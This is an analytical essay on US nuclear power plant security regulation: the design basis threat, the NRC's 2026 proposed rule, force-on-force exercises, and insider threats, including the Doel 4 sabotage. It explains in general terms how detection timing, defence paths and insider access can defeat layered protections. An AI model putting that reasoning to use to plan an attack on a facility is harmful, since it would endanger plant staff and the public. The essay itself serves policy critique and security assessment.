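The limit on the number of attackers is much harder to find. If twelve attackers would overwhelm a plant's guards, its owner could hire more guards or build stronger walls, and no weapons law would prevent it. Cost is the obvious reason not to expect this of the owner, but the NRC may not use it. In 1987, in a case that the Union of Concerned Scientists had brought, a federal appeals court ruled that the commission cannot weigh economic factors when it decides how much protection is adequate. Several commenters suspected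 that cost was still the real basis of the criterion.

The NRC accepts the ruling and says it complied. It adds that cost may play a part when it chooses among methods of implementing particular requirements, as described in the restricted documents that also contain the details of the attackers. The distinction between setting the threat and implementing it may be clear to someone who can read those documents, but it is hard for anyone else to check. The IAEA's method, by contrast, openly allows officials to consider cost when they adjust the description of the threat.

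The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, did have access to the secret process. Its March 2006 report, GAO-06-388, examined how the NRC had arrived at the stronger DBT of 2003 and found the process generally logical and well defined. However, the NRC's threat assessment staff had sent draft changes to the industry, which objected to some of them, including certain weapons, and the staff had then revised some of its recommendations. NRC officials told the auditors that the revisions came from further analysis of intelligence, but the GAO concluded that the process had still made them appear to reflect what the industry thought it could feasibly defend against.

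This evidence does not prove that the industry weakened the DBT. The officials' explanation may be correct, and operators often know things about a proposed requirement that the regulator should hear. The GAO's criticism was that the people who estimated T were also collecting complaints about G. It recommended that a different office gather the industry's views and that the commissioners, who had no explicit criteria for deciding what a private guard force could reasonably face, be given some.

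Under the second recommendation, the commissioners would have to write down which factors they considered and how much each one counted, so a later reader with clearance could at least see whether T or G had set a given entry. In the 2007 notice, the NRC told commenters who found the criterion unclear that detailed criteria would be "unduly restrictive" and would limit its judgement, which it based on thirty years of regulating nuclear security. A regulator does need some room for judgement, because no formula could anticipate every new weapon, but the commission could have published a list of relevant factors and kept that room.

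Some commenters argued that the federal government should protect the plants if private guards could not stop an attack. The NRC replied that it had no authority to do this and did not think it wise. Federal guards and reactor staff would answer to different chains of command, which could cause confusion in an emergency. The commission estimated that it would need more than 7,000 new federal workers, over twice its staff at the time, and that the cost might well exceed $1 billion a year. It also cited a 1976 study that found properly trained private guards would be just as effective.

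These are reasonable objections to a federal guard force. They also show that G depends partly on policy. A country that stationed soldiers at its plants could set a higher line than one that relied on private guards, even if both faced the same enemies.

Taking the defender's limits into account is sensible, and the IAEA recommends it. But the NRC then infers that the public has adequate protection if operators design their defences around the DBT. That follows if T is no greater than G; otherwise, it follows only if somebody else can stop the attackers between G and T.

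The NRC expects help from police, the armed forces and other agencies. Several commenters wanted it to say exactly where the operator's responsibility ends and the government's begins. The NRC answered that a fixed boundary was "neither possible nor desirable", and that guards facing a stronger force would keep fighting with gradually decreasing effectiveness. The clear advantage is that no operator can tell its guards to stand down when there are more attackers than the design basis threat specifies. But the answer is hard to reconcile with a method meant to define how much protection is enough.

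### What a court can check

People who think a regulator has drawn the line in the wrong place can sue, but the judges may know little more than the challengers do. The advocacy group Public Citizen and others asked a federal appeals court, the Ninth Circuit, to overturn the 2007 rule because it left out attacks from the air. In *Public Citizen v. NRC* (2009), the court refused. It found that the commission had considered such attacks, as Congress required, and had reasonably left them out of the DBT.

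A ruling of this kind gives the DBT only limited support. American judges who review an agency's rule ask whether the agency followed the law and gave adequate reasons. They do not decide how many attackers a plant should be able to defeat, and the Ninth Circuit did not rule that any plant was safe.

German judges went further in June 2013, when the Higher Administrative Court in Schleswig upheld a local resident's challenge and annulled the licence for a spent fuel store at Brunsbüttel, on the Elbe. German law requires the operator of such a store to show the necessary protection against attacks by third parties, and the authorities keep the detailed assumptions about attackers secret, as US authorities do. The court held that the Federal Office for Radiation Protection, which had issued the licence, had not properly investigated and assessed the dangers of a deliberate crash of a very large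 airliner and an attack with anti-tank weapons.

The office had withheld some of its security documents from the case to keep them secret. The judges ruled that the office had not shown enough work to support its conclusion, and they would not assume that the missing work was adequate. They did not find that the store was unsafe. In January 2015 the Federal Administrative Court refused to allow an appeal, which made the ruling final.

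The two cases are only partly comparable, because the American one was about a general rule, the German one was about a single licence, and the two countries give their judges different tasks. Still, they show who can be disadvantaged by secrecy. In Schleswig, the court counted gaps in the evidence against the authority that had created them. That gives officials a strong reason to document how they chose which attackers to plan for, but it also means that a court can overturn a licence because the state withheld something it had good reason to hide. The German parliament evidently thought the balance was wrong, and in 2021 it amended the Atomic Energy Act to strengthen the authorities' right to make these judgements with less scrutiny from the courts.

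### The 2026 proposal

In May 2025 President Trump ordered the NRC to revise its regulations. The order called for reactor security rules that would reduce unnecessary burdens and respond to "credible risks". The NRC (2026) published the result, *Modernizing Security Requirements*, in June 2026. Its chairman, Ho Nieh, said the existing rules had for too long reflected "the threats and technologies of the past" (American Nuclear Society, *NRC proposes security regulation changes*).

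Comments were due by 27 July, but on 17 July the NRC extended the deadline in *Extension of Comment Period on Modernizing Security Requirements* (2026). It had not issued a final rule by then, so everything below was still a proposal.

Despite the chairman's remark, the NRC describes no change to the attackers in 10 CFR 73.1 in its explanation of the physical security measures, and operators of reactors with something to defend would still have to protect against the DBT as stated there. The commission may have changed the restricted details, which it can do without telling the public. The proposal would openly change how operators meet the DBT, what counts as a successful attack, and which sites have to meet the DBT.

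Some of the changes are mostly changes of wording. Operators currently have to provide "high assurance" of protection, and under the new text they would have to provide "reasonable assurance". The commissioners decided in 2016 that the two phrases mean much the same thing and that security rules should not aim at zero risk. Other changes replace fixed requirements with general ones. Operators would have more freedom over lighting, searches and the clear zones along fences, as long as they could still detect and stop the attackers. They would also run fewer drills. Existing plants that comply with the present rules could keep their security programmes unchanged.

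The industry would receive almost all of the estimated savings, $557 million of the $561 million in the lower of the NRC's two estimates. The figures cover the whole package, so they do not show how much companies would save on guards.

The Union of Concerned Scientists objects that owners would use their new freedom to weaken protection. The commission answers that every plant would still have to meet the same performance standard. Both could be right, because an owner with more guards than the plant needs to defeat the DBT could dismiss the extra ones and still meet the standard. This would not make the public less safe if the DBT is a good upper limit on real attackers, but if real attackers might be stronger, it would remove an unrecognized safety margin.

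In its proposed change to the definition of contraband, the NRC bases a limit on what the defender can do, as it did with aircraft in 2007. The current definition of items that guards must keep out includes disease-causing agents. The NRC wants to remove them because identifying them would exceed "the reasonable capabilities" of an operator's security programme. It does not claim that attackers have become less likely to use them.

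The proposed change to what counts as a successful defence could matter more. Operators must currently prevent significant damage to the reactor core and sabotage of spent fuel. Under the proposal, they would have to prevent any release of radioactive material that would give people more than a specified dose. The NRC says that existing plants would meet this standard by continuing to protect the core and the fuel, and that the new wording suits reactors without a conventional core. But it appears that a defence would still legally succeed if attackers damaged the core without causing a release that large.

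This change makes it possible to ask whether a plant needs to defend anything. The proposal would bring the idea of achievable target sets, already part of the optional rules for newer reactors, into the main security regulation for power reactors. A target set would be achievable only if three things were true:

- The attackers in the DBT could destroy or disable it.
- Nobody could repair the situation in time to prevent a release above the dose limit.
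- Its loss would irreversibly lead to such a release.

If an operator found no achievable target sets, without relying on any action by guards or staff, it would be exempt from the rest of that regulation, including the requirement for an armed response. Other rules, such as those on cybersecurity and access to the plant, would still apply. If the finding depended on people's actions, the operator would have to make sure they could carry them out during an attack. An operator with achievable target sets would need a full security programme.

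This may be sensible for a well-designed small reactor, since guards are of little use where no attack could cause a disaster. But it relies more heavily on the DBT than before. For example, a reactor might cool itself without pumps and sit under a concrete slab. The attackers in the DBT cannot carry enough explosives to break the slab, so the operator employs no armed guards. If a threat review two years later concluded that attackers could bring heavier explosives, the operator would have to create a defence from nothing, whereas an ordinary plant would only have to improve its existing one. Whether the operator needed that defence would depend on a figure in a restricted document.

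At present, a spent fuel store that operates under a reactor owner's general licence has to protect against the DBT. Under the proposal, the owner of a store outside an operating reactor's protected area could choose a different set of rules, and the NRC states that the owner would then no longer have to implement measures against the DBT. The commission argues that fuel in dry casks, with no working reactor beside it, poses a much lower risk. Engineering studies that it described in 2007 partly support this, since they found that even the impact of a large aircraft was very unlikely to cause a significant release from a cask. At Brunsbüttel, by contrast, a store of fuel in casks lost its licence because the authority had not examined certain attacks closely enough.

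The proposal also affects the criterion behind the DBT. Today a power reactor must have at least ten armed responders. The NRC would drop that minimum and let each operator decide how many it needs. An operator could also rely on police or other armed responders from outside the site, either alongside its own guards or, with the commission's advance approval, in place of them.

The legal limits on private guards' weapons have been one of the main reasons for keeping the DBT where it is. If a plant's armed defenders were all police officers, those limits would no longer apply in the same way, and the commission would need another reason not to raise the DBT. An operator that wanted to depend on the police alone would also have to convince the commissioners that enough officers could arrive before the attackers reached their target. While the NRC was preparing the 2007 rule, two commenters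 warned that outside help might not reach a plant in time, especially in large cities, and the commission treated the matter as beyond the rule's scope.

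## How a plant shows it can defeat the specified attackers

Any armed response to an attack on a plant must arrive before the attackers finish, so outside police could replace the plant's own guards only if they could get there in time. Security designers therefore treat an attack as a race, timed from detection, when a sensor or a guard notices the attackers and someone confirms that the alarm is real. Delay is the time that fences, doors and distance add to the attack. Response is the arrival of enough armed defenders to stop it. The *Nuclear Security Awareness Guide*, a British introduction for non-specialists from the National Nuclear Laboratory and Global Nuclear Security Partners, compares the time attackers need to overcome a plant's defences with the response they would face.

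Delaying attackers helps only after the first alarm has alerted the guards. A steel door that takes an hour to cut through gives the guards an hour only if an alarm sounds when the cutting starts. If the alarm comes too late, the attackers finish before the guards arrive.

### Which alarms count

Suppose that in Tarvonia, the invented country whose DBT lists ten armed attackers, guards need seven minutes to reach the reactor's cooling equipment in force. Suppose also that each sensor, if it works, raises the alarm as soon as the attackers start to breach its barrier.

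| Stage of the route | Sensor? | Minutes the stage takes | Minutes left when it begins |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outer fence | Yes | 1 | 11 |
| Open ground | No | 1 | 10 |
| Building door | Yes | 4 | 9 |
| Inner door | Yes | 3 | 5 |
| Disabling the equipment | No | 2 | 2 |

An alarm at the fence or the building door leaves the guards enough time. An alarm at the inner door leaves only five minutes, so the guards arrive two minutes late. Designers call the building door the critical detection point because it is the last place where an alarm brings the guards in time. Even a perfect sensor at the inner door would not help. The existing sensor there would become useful if the guards arrived in four minutes, or if the delay behind the door were three minutes longer.

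### From a race to a number

The standard formula combines the race with the fight that follows it:

system effectiveness = probability of interruption × probability of neutralization

Interruption means that the defenders confront the attackers before they finish. Neutralization means that the defenders then kill them, capture them or drive them off. The result is the estimated chance that the security system defeats a given attacker on a given path.

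Suppose the fence sensor has a 0.9 chance of producing an alarm that the guards act on, and the building door's sensor has a 0.8 chance. The attackers then have a 0.1 × 0.2, or 0.02, chance of getting past both unnoticed. If the guards always arrive within their seven minutes, the probability of interruption is 0.98. The guards have a 0.85 chance of winning the fight against ten attackers, so system effectiveness is 0.98 × 0.85, or about 0.83.

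| Case | Interruption | Neutralization | System effectiveness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ten attackers, both sensors working | 0.98 | 0.85 | 0.83 |
| Fifteen attackers, both sensors working | 0.98 | 0.50 | 0.49 |
| Ten attackers, fence sensor lost | 0.80 | 0.85 | 0.68 |
| Ten attackers, both sensors lost | 0 | 0.85 | 0 |
| Ten attackers with faster cutting tools | 0.90 | 0.85 | 0.77 |

The plant, including its sensors, doors and guards, is the same in the first two rows, but five more attackers reduce a fairly good defence to about even odds. A figure of 0.83 is meaningless unless it is given with the number of attackers, here ten, and their equipment.

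When both sensors fail, the guards are as good as ever but never get to fight in time. (In reality somebody might happen to look out of a window, but a careful planner gives no credit for that.)

In the last row, the faster tools open the building door in one minute instead of four. An alarm there now leaves six minutes, which is too few, so that sensor no longer counts even though it still works. Only the fence sensor does, and the chance of detecting the attackers in time falls to 0.9.

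Multiplying 0.1 by 0.2 also assumes that the two sensors fail independently, so that a miss at the fence makes a miss at the door no more likely. If both alarms reach the guards through one control room, and there is a 1 in 10 chance that the room is out of action when the attack comes, interruption drops to 0.9 × 0.98, or about 0.88, and effectiveness to 0.75. The two sensors together are then slightly worse than the fence sensor would be alone with its own separate line. If an attacker can reliably disable the control room, effectiveness is zero however good the sensors are. The two cooling pumps had the same problem, but it is harder to notice here because the sensors look so different.

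Each effectiveness figure also applies to only one path. If a second route, from the river, avoids the fence sensor, effectiveness along it is only 0.68, and attackers who have studied the plant will come that way. The plant's overall effectiveness is therefore the lowest figure for any path. National Nuclear Laboratory and Global Nuclear Security Partners usually begin by analysing the possible paths to find the most vulnerable, and then work through specific attack scenarios. They advise assessors to walk the routes themselves and not to assume that attackers will behave rationally or obey safety requirements. An intruder who ignores radiation warnings, for example, may save several minutes.

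### Where the numbers come from

Some of the inputs are easy to measure. An operator can test a sensor a hundred times and time someone cutting through a sample door. British assessors should use timings from the National Protective Security Authority, a government body, where available. They should document any judgement that replaces a measurement and support it with expert opinion. They have to repeat the assessment if the DBT changes, and people who had no part in the work review it.

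Neutralization is much harder to estimate, because there are no records of real battles at the plant. If the true value for Tarvonia's guards could be anything from 0.70 to 0.95, system effectiveness could be anything from 0.69 to 0.93, so the second decimal place in 0.83 is meaningless. Operators can narrow the range with computer simulations, wargames, tabletop exercises, expert judgement and staged fights. British regulators let the operator choose the technique, while American law requires a staged fight.

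### Mock attacks

A force-on-force exercise is a mock attack on a plant by a trained team with the characteristics specified in the DBT. The NRC has held these exercises at US power plants since 1991, according to Nuclear News' *NRC approves overhaul of FOF inspections, baseline security programs* (2026).

When the NRC tested a plant with a mock attack in 2025, its inspectors first spent a week there. They toured the site, studied the defence and played through attacks on a model of the plant. They then wrote scenarios aimed at suspected weaknesses, with help from serving members of US Special Operations Command. The mock attackers had two weeks to plan and rehearse, during which the operator could object that a scenario was unrealistic or went beyond the DBT. The inspectors then returned to watch the attack, in which both sides used laser equipment and blank ammunition. A second guard force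 stayed out of the exercise and kept protecting the plant.

The NRC rates an exercise ineffective if the attackers simulate destroying a complete target set, and marginal if they simulate destroying only part of it before the guards stop them. An exercise can also be indeterminate, for instance because the guards won with tactics that were not in their plan or training. Inspectors want to know whether the plan works, and improvised tactics may not work again.

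Edwin Lyman, who directs nuclear power safety at the Union of Concerned Scientists, reports in *The NRC is Regulating Nuclear Security like it's September 10, 2001* (2026) that by 1998 the NRC had tested 57 of the 68 plants then operating in its first programme. At 27 of the 57, the guards failed to stop the attackers from achieving a simulated meltdown, even though the owners had strengthened their security beforehand. Lyman writes that the embarrassed industry pressed the NRC to end the programme, which it did that summer. The NRC reinstated the exercises after Captain David Orrik, who led the test team, filed a formal dissent and other staff leaked the dispute to the press.

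The industry then proposed to run its own exercises, with the NRC observing. According to Lyman, the NRC was about to agree when the September 2001 attacks made the idea politically impossible. The NRC suspended the exercises while it reviewed its whole security programme, and it started a redesigned version in November 2004. In the Energy Policy Act of 2005, Congress required exercises at least once every three years. They must simulate the DBT as far as practicable, and the NRC must mitigate conflicts of interest that could influence the results.

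Guards have done much better since then. The Congressional Research Service reports that the NRC held 23 inspections in 2012, and that the attackers destroyed a complete target set in one exercise. The NRC's *Report to Congress on the Security Inspection Program for Commercial Power Reactors* covers 33 exercises in 2025, at 17 power plants and one fuel facility. Thirty were effective, one was marginal and two were ineffective. From 2018 to 2025, eight exercises were ineffective, with no more than two in any year. The NRC graded the resulting findings Green, which means very low security significance, even though the guards had lost everything they were there to protect in the simulation.

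Failures fell from 27 at 57 plants to two in 33 exercises. These figures aren't directly comparable because the programme changed in between, but the NRC also strengthened the DBT in 2003, which should have made the exercises harder for plants to pass. Lyman, a critic of the industry, accepts that security performance has improved significantly, though he estimates that five to ten percent of plants still fail each year.

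A single plant's record is much weaker evidence. If exercises were independent trials, a plant with a true effectiveness of 0.68, the figure for Tarvonia without its fence sensor, would win two in a row 46 percent of the time. A plant at 0.83 would do so 69 percent of the time. Two wins in three years therefore do little to distinguish the weaker plant from the stronger one. Because inspectors target suspected weaknesses, a win is stronger evidence than this calculation suggests, but nobody could derive a probability from it.

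The exercises are more useful for finding faults. The NRC says that even after many rounds, they still reveal weaknesses that are hard to see in a security plan. It mentions advice to guards on how to move and identify targets so that they do not shoot each other.

### How realistic the exercises are

An operator knows weeks ahead when the mock attack will come, and the guards who take part are waiting for it. An exercise may therefore be a decent test of how well the guards fight, but a poor one of whether anyone would notice an unexpected intruder. It is better evidence for the neutralization term in the formula than for the interruption term.

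Other artificial elements can favour either side. Michael King (2026) acknowledges in *Recommendations for Revising the Security Baseline Inspection Program*, a paper NRC staff sent to the commissioners in February, that simulations and time-outs can skew the results. To reduce the problem, the staff planned to stop staging certain tactics that are difficult to simulate fairly and to look for weaknesses to those tactics in ordinary inspections. They also planned to score each scenario for complexity and limit how many attributes of the DBT it could combine. The industry was developing the scoring method, modelled on one at the Department of Energy, and the NRC would evaluate it before use.

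The limit has some justification, because no real group is likely to use every weapon and tactic in the DBT at once, and an exercise teaches little if referees spend most of it describing simulated explosions. King concedes only that the changes might create a "perception" that exercises do not test the full DBT. But the gap would be real, since no exercise would test a combination that the DBT allows and the limit excludes. King also wants scenarios to remain reasonable for a private security force to defend against. That criterion already limits the DBT itself, so applying it to scenarios as well would lower the standard a second time.

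### Who runs the test

The number of exercises the NRC runs at each plant in a three-year cycle had fallen from three to two by 2014, and in January 2026 it fell to one. The NRC would also closely observe one exercise run by the operator. A month later King proposed returning to two NRC exercises, held during a single visit, and dropping the observed one. He argued in his paper that a single exercise may end quickly or test only one narrow line of attack.

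The Nuclear Energy Institute had asked in July 2025 for an end to the NRC-run exercises. King's paper did not recommend that, but the commissioners chose it. The commission's secretary, Carrie Safford (2026), sent King their decision of 2 April 2026 in *Staff Requirements*. The decision keeps one NRC-run exercise and one observed exercise for the current cycle, 2026 to 2028. After that, the NRC will run no exercises and will observe one operator-run exercise per cycle. The staff must explain by June 2028 how the change will work.

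Two other changes apply sooner. Operators may take a larger part in writing the scenarios. Under King's proposal, which the commissioners approved, the NRC would choose the target sets, lines of attack and attackers' attributes, the operator would build a scenario from them, and the NRC would have to approve it. The commissioners also agreed that exercises should focus on learning and correcting weaknesses. King had proposed dropping the labels "effective" and "ineffective", which he blamed for a "win or lose" mindset, and no longer treating a lost exercise as a finding in itself. The annual report to Congress would then have no formal outcomes to list.

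In the Union of Concerned Scientists' *US Nuclear Counter-Terrorism Inspections Weakened as NRC Loses Independence* (2026), Lyman argues that exercises run entirely by a plant's own managers and staff create a conflict of interest that violates the NRC's mandate from Congress. He objects that the NRC will "passively observe" a stage-managed event, which he compares to professional wrestling. In a Reuters report by Timothy Gardner (2026), the NRC answered that moving from pass or fail to a focus on training means that "potential conflict of interest concerns are significantly reduced".

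This answer is partly right. An operator that isn't graded has less reason to arrange a win, and a plant that hides its faults from its own trainers is wasting its money. But the operator would still have to pay for whatever an exercise showed to be necessary, such as more guards or another barrier, so an easy exercise would still be cheaper than a hard one. The NRC has reduced the temptation to influence the verdict by removing it, but the verdicts were also how Congress and the public learned that eight exercises had failed since 2018.

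The NRC's own description of its exercises supports Lyman on the facts. The NRC lists three protections against conflicts of interest in the exercises it runs: an independent team of mock attackers, standard laser equipment that it supplies, and scenarios that it writes itself. It uses none of them when it observes an operator's exercise. The mock attackers were never fully independent, since the Nuclear Energy Institute manages one of the two teams and the plant owners Entergy and NextEra manage the other, although NRC inspectors and special forces advisers supervise both. The commissioners told the staff to look for unintended consequences of "moving away" from the NRC's equipment and mock attackers, so they evidently expect to give up both.

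It is less clear whether the new arrangement breaks the law. The 2005 act requires the NRC to conduct the security evaluations, which seems to mean more than observing them, but it lets the NRC decide which steps against conflicts of interest are "necessary and appropriate". The staff could also add new safeguards before the change takes effect.

King's paper compares giving operators a larger role in mock attacks with their role in emergency drills, for which they already develop the scenarios. The comparison is weaker than it looks, because an observer can judge the severity of a simulated pipe break by reading the script, while the severity of a mock attack depends on how hard the attackers try, which a script cannot show.

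The commissioners ordered prompt changes to oversight if performance declines significantly, but a slow decline could be hard to tell from ordinary variation. Each plant will have only one exercise every three years, with no formal outcomes, and the scenarios may differ in quality from one operator to the next (a drawback acknowledged in King's paper).

### What a win says about other attackers

If Tarvonia's guards win an honest and demanding exercise against ten attackers at the building door, the result is direct evidence about those attackers on that route. Applying that evidence to other routes depends on the path analysis.

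Defeating the specified attackers shows that the plant can defeat others only if they are no stronger in any respect. For stronger attackers, the formula helps identify which part of the defense would weaken. More people or heavier weapons make neutralization less likely. Faster tools make interruption less likely because some alarms come too late. An attacker who can silence the alarms also makes interruption less likely, and no number of extra guards can make up for that.

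The guards' chance of arriving in time can drop suddenly as attackers get faster, even if their effectiveness in the fight declines gradually against a stronger force, as the NRC expects. Tarvonia's building door takes four minutes to open. If attackers needed only two, an alarm there would still leave the guards the seven minutes they need. If attackers needed any less, the alarm would come too late for the sensor to count. A plant could be within a few seconds of such a threshold and still win every exercise against attackers using the specified tools.

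Planners can look for these edges on paper by repeating the calculation with fifteen attackers, or with a door that holds for half as long, and seeing how quickly the result falls. An exercise against a stronger team would be better evidence, but official exercises are unlikely to include one because operators can challenge a scenario for going beyond the DBT.

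## Insiders

The attackers in Tarvonia's path analysis start outside the fence, but an employee with a badge can walk through it. She has less force than ten armed attackers but more access and a better knowledge of the plant, so a defence that beats them may do nothing to stop her. The second condition of the bounded-adversary assumption therefore fails for insiders, and a DBT has to describe them separately.

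### Who counts as an insider

The US rule, 10 CFR 73.1, mentions insiders twice, according to the government's online text (the eCFR's *Purpose and scope*). Outside attackers may have "knowledgeable inside assistance", which can be active, passive or both. The rule also lists "an internal threat" as a separate danger, alongside vehicle bombs and cyber attacks, without further detail. The wording before 2007, in a copy on the law website Chan Robles, was slightly more specific, describing the helper as "a knowledgeable individual" and the internal threat as "an insider, including an employee (in any position)".

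The IAEA's *Preventive and Protective Measures against Insider Threats* (2020) defines an insider as someone with authorized access to a plant, its activities or its sensitive information who could commit or aid a malicious act. This includes people with access through a computer network, as well as contractors, vendors, first responders and the regulator's inspectors if they have occasional access. The guide classifies insiders by what they are willing to do.

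| Class | What the insider does | What would probably stop them |
|---|---|---|
| Unwitting | Helps an attacker without knowing it, for example by opening a disguised email link | Training, since there is no bad intent to find |
| Passive | Supplies information and nothing else | A high chance of being identified |
| Active, non-violent | Uses stealth or deceit, alone or to help others | A high chance of being identified, or a challenge from a colleague |
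| Active, violent | Does the same, and will also use force against people | The same armed response as for an outsider |

Any of the last three may act alone or collude with outsiders or other insiders, and a non-violent insider may turn violent.

The NRC defines insiders more narrowly than the IAEA. When a commenter on the 2007 rule asked it to include first responders and members of the National Guard, the NRC refused, saying that they do not work for the operator, it has no authority over them, their own organizations screen them, and they do not get unescorted access to the protected area. The NRC would count an attacker who had infiltrated a police force as an outsider using deception. This is partly a matter of labels, since the operator still has to defend against deception. But the first two reasons concern the NRC's powers and have no bearing on how likely a police officer is to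 be disloyal.

### Why layers stop adding up

The IAEA attributes an insider's advantage to her access to equipment and information, her authority to carry out operations and perhaps give orders, and her knowledge of what matters and how the plant protects it. She may need only one of these. For example, a manager at head office may rarely visit the plant but still have the authority to order a delivery.

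Because of these advantages, the kind of multiplication used for Tarvonia's two sensors can underestimate an insider's chance of success. Suppose that a search at the gate, a locked door and an alarm on the equipment each have a 0.9 chance of stopping a stranger. If they work independently, his chance of getting past all three is 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1, or 1 in 1,000. A technician whose job takes her through the gate and the door faces only the alarm, so her chance is 1 in 10, a hundred times higher. If she also maintains the alarm, it may not stop her at all.

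The three layers share no mechanical parts, but the technician's job connects them. To find this kind of weakness, a planner has to go through the staff list as well as the drawings and work out which layers would still stand in each person's way.

Outside attackers have to finish before the guards arrive, but an insider can choose when to act, take one step, wait weeks to see whether anyone has noticed, and then take another. The IAEA says that a path or timeline "may or may not be relevant" to such cases, so the usual effectiveness formula may not apply either. For a non-violent insider, the agency redefines neutralization as identifying her rather than defeating her in a fight.

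### The measures and what each assumes

**Background checks.** In the United States, the operator decides who may enter the protected area unescorted, under an access authorization programme that must meet NRC requirements. The IAEA recommends verifying an applicant's identity and work history and looking for possible motives, such as debts, a grievance, dependence on drugs or anything a blackmailer could use. Operators should repeat the checks during employment, more often and more thoroughly for people such as network administrators, and managers should learn to notice and report worrying behaviour. National privacy laws may limit these measures.

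These checks work only if bad intent leaves signs and somebody reads them correctly. Even quite a good check can flag mostly honest people, because so few workers are dangerous. Suppose one of a plant's 1,000 workers intends harm, and a check has an 80 percent chance of flagging her but also flags 2 percent of the honest workers. It will flag about 20 honest people and has a 1 in 5 chance of missing her. Only about one in 26 of the people flagged is dangerous. The operator can't reasonably dismiss everyone flagged, but it can reduce their access while it investigates further, as the IAEA suggests.

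Background checks miss some insiders because there is nothing to find at the time. A worker may develop a grievance ten years after joining, or a gang may coerce a previously loyal worker by threatening his family. The IAEA lists coercion among insiders' motives, along with money, ideology, revenge and ego.

American fitness-for-duty rules require nuclear operators to test workers for drugs and alcohol, limit their working hours, and keep anyone who appears impaired away from important work. The rules are mostly for safety, but they also help security, because an addicted worker is easier to bribe or blackmail and a tired or drunk one is less likely to notice what a colleague is doing. A saboteur who is sober, healthy and well rested will pass every test, because the tests only look for impairment.

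Under separation of duties, the operator divides areas, tasks, working hours and information so that no single person has enough of them to complete a malicious act. This is more robust than a background check because it doesn't require anyone to judge character. It also forces an insider to step outside her normal work, which makes colleagues more likely to notice her.

Protection against insiders rests on the assumption that nobody has access to everything. A plant can write that into its rules, but the people who issue badges and administer computer accounts still control who gets access. Computers also make it harder to keep access divided. The IAEA warns that an insider with privileged access to computers might compromise several physically separate systems remotely and at the same time. Putting two pumps in separate locked rooms may therefore stop a mechanic from tampering with both,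 but not a computer administrator.

Under the two-person rule, some areas and tasks require two authorized people, who watch each other. The IAEA says both should have a clear view of each other and of what they are protecting, and enough training to recognize a wrong action. It adds that the rule works only if they do not become complacent, for instance through long friendship, and advises managers to rotate the pairs.

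The two-person rule protects the plant only if the second person is honest, competent and paying attention. Training and rotation help with competence and attention, but the rule relies on background checks for honesty, so the two measures are less independent than they seem. Bad screening can let through both the saboteur and the colleague who is supposed to stop her.

The IAEA concedes that measures to prevent insider threats are hard to evaluate in numbers. An operator can test whether staff follow the two-person rule, but it has no good way to measure how many saboteurs it has turned away through interviews.

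### Doel 4

On 5 August 2014 the Doel 4 reactor, near Antwerp, shut down automatically after somebody drained the lubricating oil from its steam turbine by opening a valve meant for emergencies such as a fire. About 65,000 litres ran out in 37 minutes, according to VRT NWS's *Enquiry into Doel 4 sabotage centres on terrorism*. The 1,700-tonne turbine was severely damaged, and repairs cost 30 million euros (AFP, *Drone spotted over Belgium nuclear plant*, 2014). With other reactors already out of service, the shutdown left Belgium without half of its nuclear capacity (Power Engineering, *Electrabel confirms Doel 4 nuclear power plant sabotage*, 2014). The reactor restarted on 19 December.

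The turbine is in the non-nuclear part of the plant. Industrial Info reported that the incident rated level 1, near the bottom of the international scale for nuclear events, and did not affect the safety of staff or the public. It was therefore probably not radiological sabotage under the American definition. An operator could meet a DBT written to prevent radiation releases and still lose a turbine this way.

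A spokesman for the plant's owner said within days that no outsiders had got in. The investigation then took seven years. The Brussels Times' *Enquiry into nuclear plant sabotage comes to no conclusion* summarizes what it found:

- An employee or subcontractor did it, someone with a legitimate reason to be in the area.
- No camera covered the valve, and the badge system was poor.
- The plant introduced a "four eyes" rule, requiring at least two people in strategic areas, only after the sabotage.
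- There had been other suspicious acts, including glue in locks.

The investigating magistrate charged nobody. When the newspaper reported this, federal prosecutors still had to decide whether the objections against certain people were serious enough for a trial. In *Doel 4*, Electrabel regrets that the investigation could not identify the person responsible. The motive is also unknown. The head of Belgium's threat-analysis body said in 2014 that investigators were concentrating on terrorism, but prosecutors would neither confirm nor rule out that motive.

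Doel 4 is one case, and because no culprit has been identified, it cannot show which check failed or whether a colleague helped. It does show how much deterring insiders depends on being able to identify them. The IAEA expects a non-violent insider to abandon the attempt if she is likely to be identified, and access records are supposed to give investigators a list of suspects. Without a camera or reliable badge records, whoever opened the valve had much less reason to fear being identified.

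Four months before the sabotage, Bunn and Sagan (2014) published *A Worst Practices Guide to Insider Threats*, a collection of ten case studies of what organizations should not do about insiders. The guide describes earlier sabotage at reactors, including a case in which an insider detonated explosives on the steel head of a reactor's pressure vessel. Many of these saboteurs apparently wanted to send management a message, not to spread radioactivity, but Bunn and Sagan argue that someone with worse intentions could have used the same access.

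Insiders committed or helped with every theft of nuclear material whose circumstances are known. Bunn and Sagan think insiders were involved in the other thefts too, because nobody noticed that the material was missing. The thefts are strong evidence that insiders matter, but less direct evidence about sabotage, because a saboteur doesn't need to get anything out of the plant.

Nuclear safety has regular channels for sharing accidents and near misses between companies and countries, but in 2014 Bunn and Sagan found nothing comparable in nuclear security. The operators of a plant without cameras near an important valve may never learn that another plant had the same gap. Without such reports, regulators also have little evidence for deciding how many insiders a DBT should assume.

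### How many insiders to assume

The number of insiders that American operators must plan for is not public. After Congress told the NRC to consider help from several employees, the agency deleted the word "individual" from its rule to allow flexibility in the number. The new text could cover one insider or five, and the restricted guidance presumably specifies how many.

Going from one insider to two in the DBT matters more than any later increase. A two-person rule is designed to protect against one of the two being disloyal. If the DBT includes two insiders who may work together, a cautious planner has to consider that they could be the pair, in which case the rule gives no protection. In general, a rule requiring n people can hold against at most n − 1 colluding insiders. An operator facing two could require three people for each sensitive task, which would take 50% more labour.

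Rotating partners is a good remedy for complacency, but it would eventually bring two conspirators together. Suppose that a plant has 50 qualified technicians, two of whom are conspirators, and picks partners at random for every shift. On any one shift, the first conspirator has a 1 in 49 chance of being paired with the second. Over 100 shifts, the chance that they are paired at least once is 1 − (48/49)^100, or about 87 percent. Fixed pairs would probably keep them apart, but would also allow the long friendships that the IAEA warns about.

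Tarvonia's DBT already has this problem. For its unarmed attackers, it lists a maintenance technician as the physical insider and an outside vendor's employee as the computer insider. It doesn't explicitly specify two insiders, but if the operator sends those two to work on a control computer together, both of the people meant to check each other under the two-person rule are possible insiders under the DBT.

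Larger groups of insiders are also harder to analyze. A plant with 500 workers has 500 possible lone insiders, 124,750 pairs and about 20.7 million groups of three. The IAEA acknowledges that the many combinations make it difficult to write enough collusion scenarios, and suggests evaluating the measures that prevent collusion instead. This is practical, but the operator still won't have tested its defenses against any particular conspiracy.

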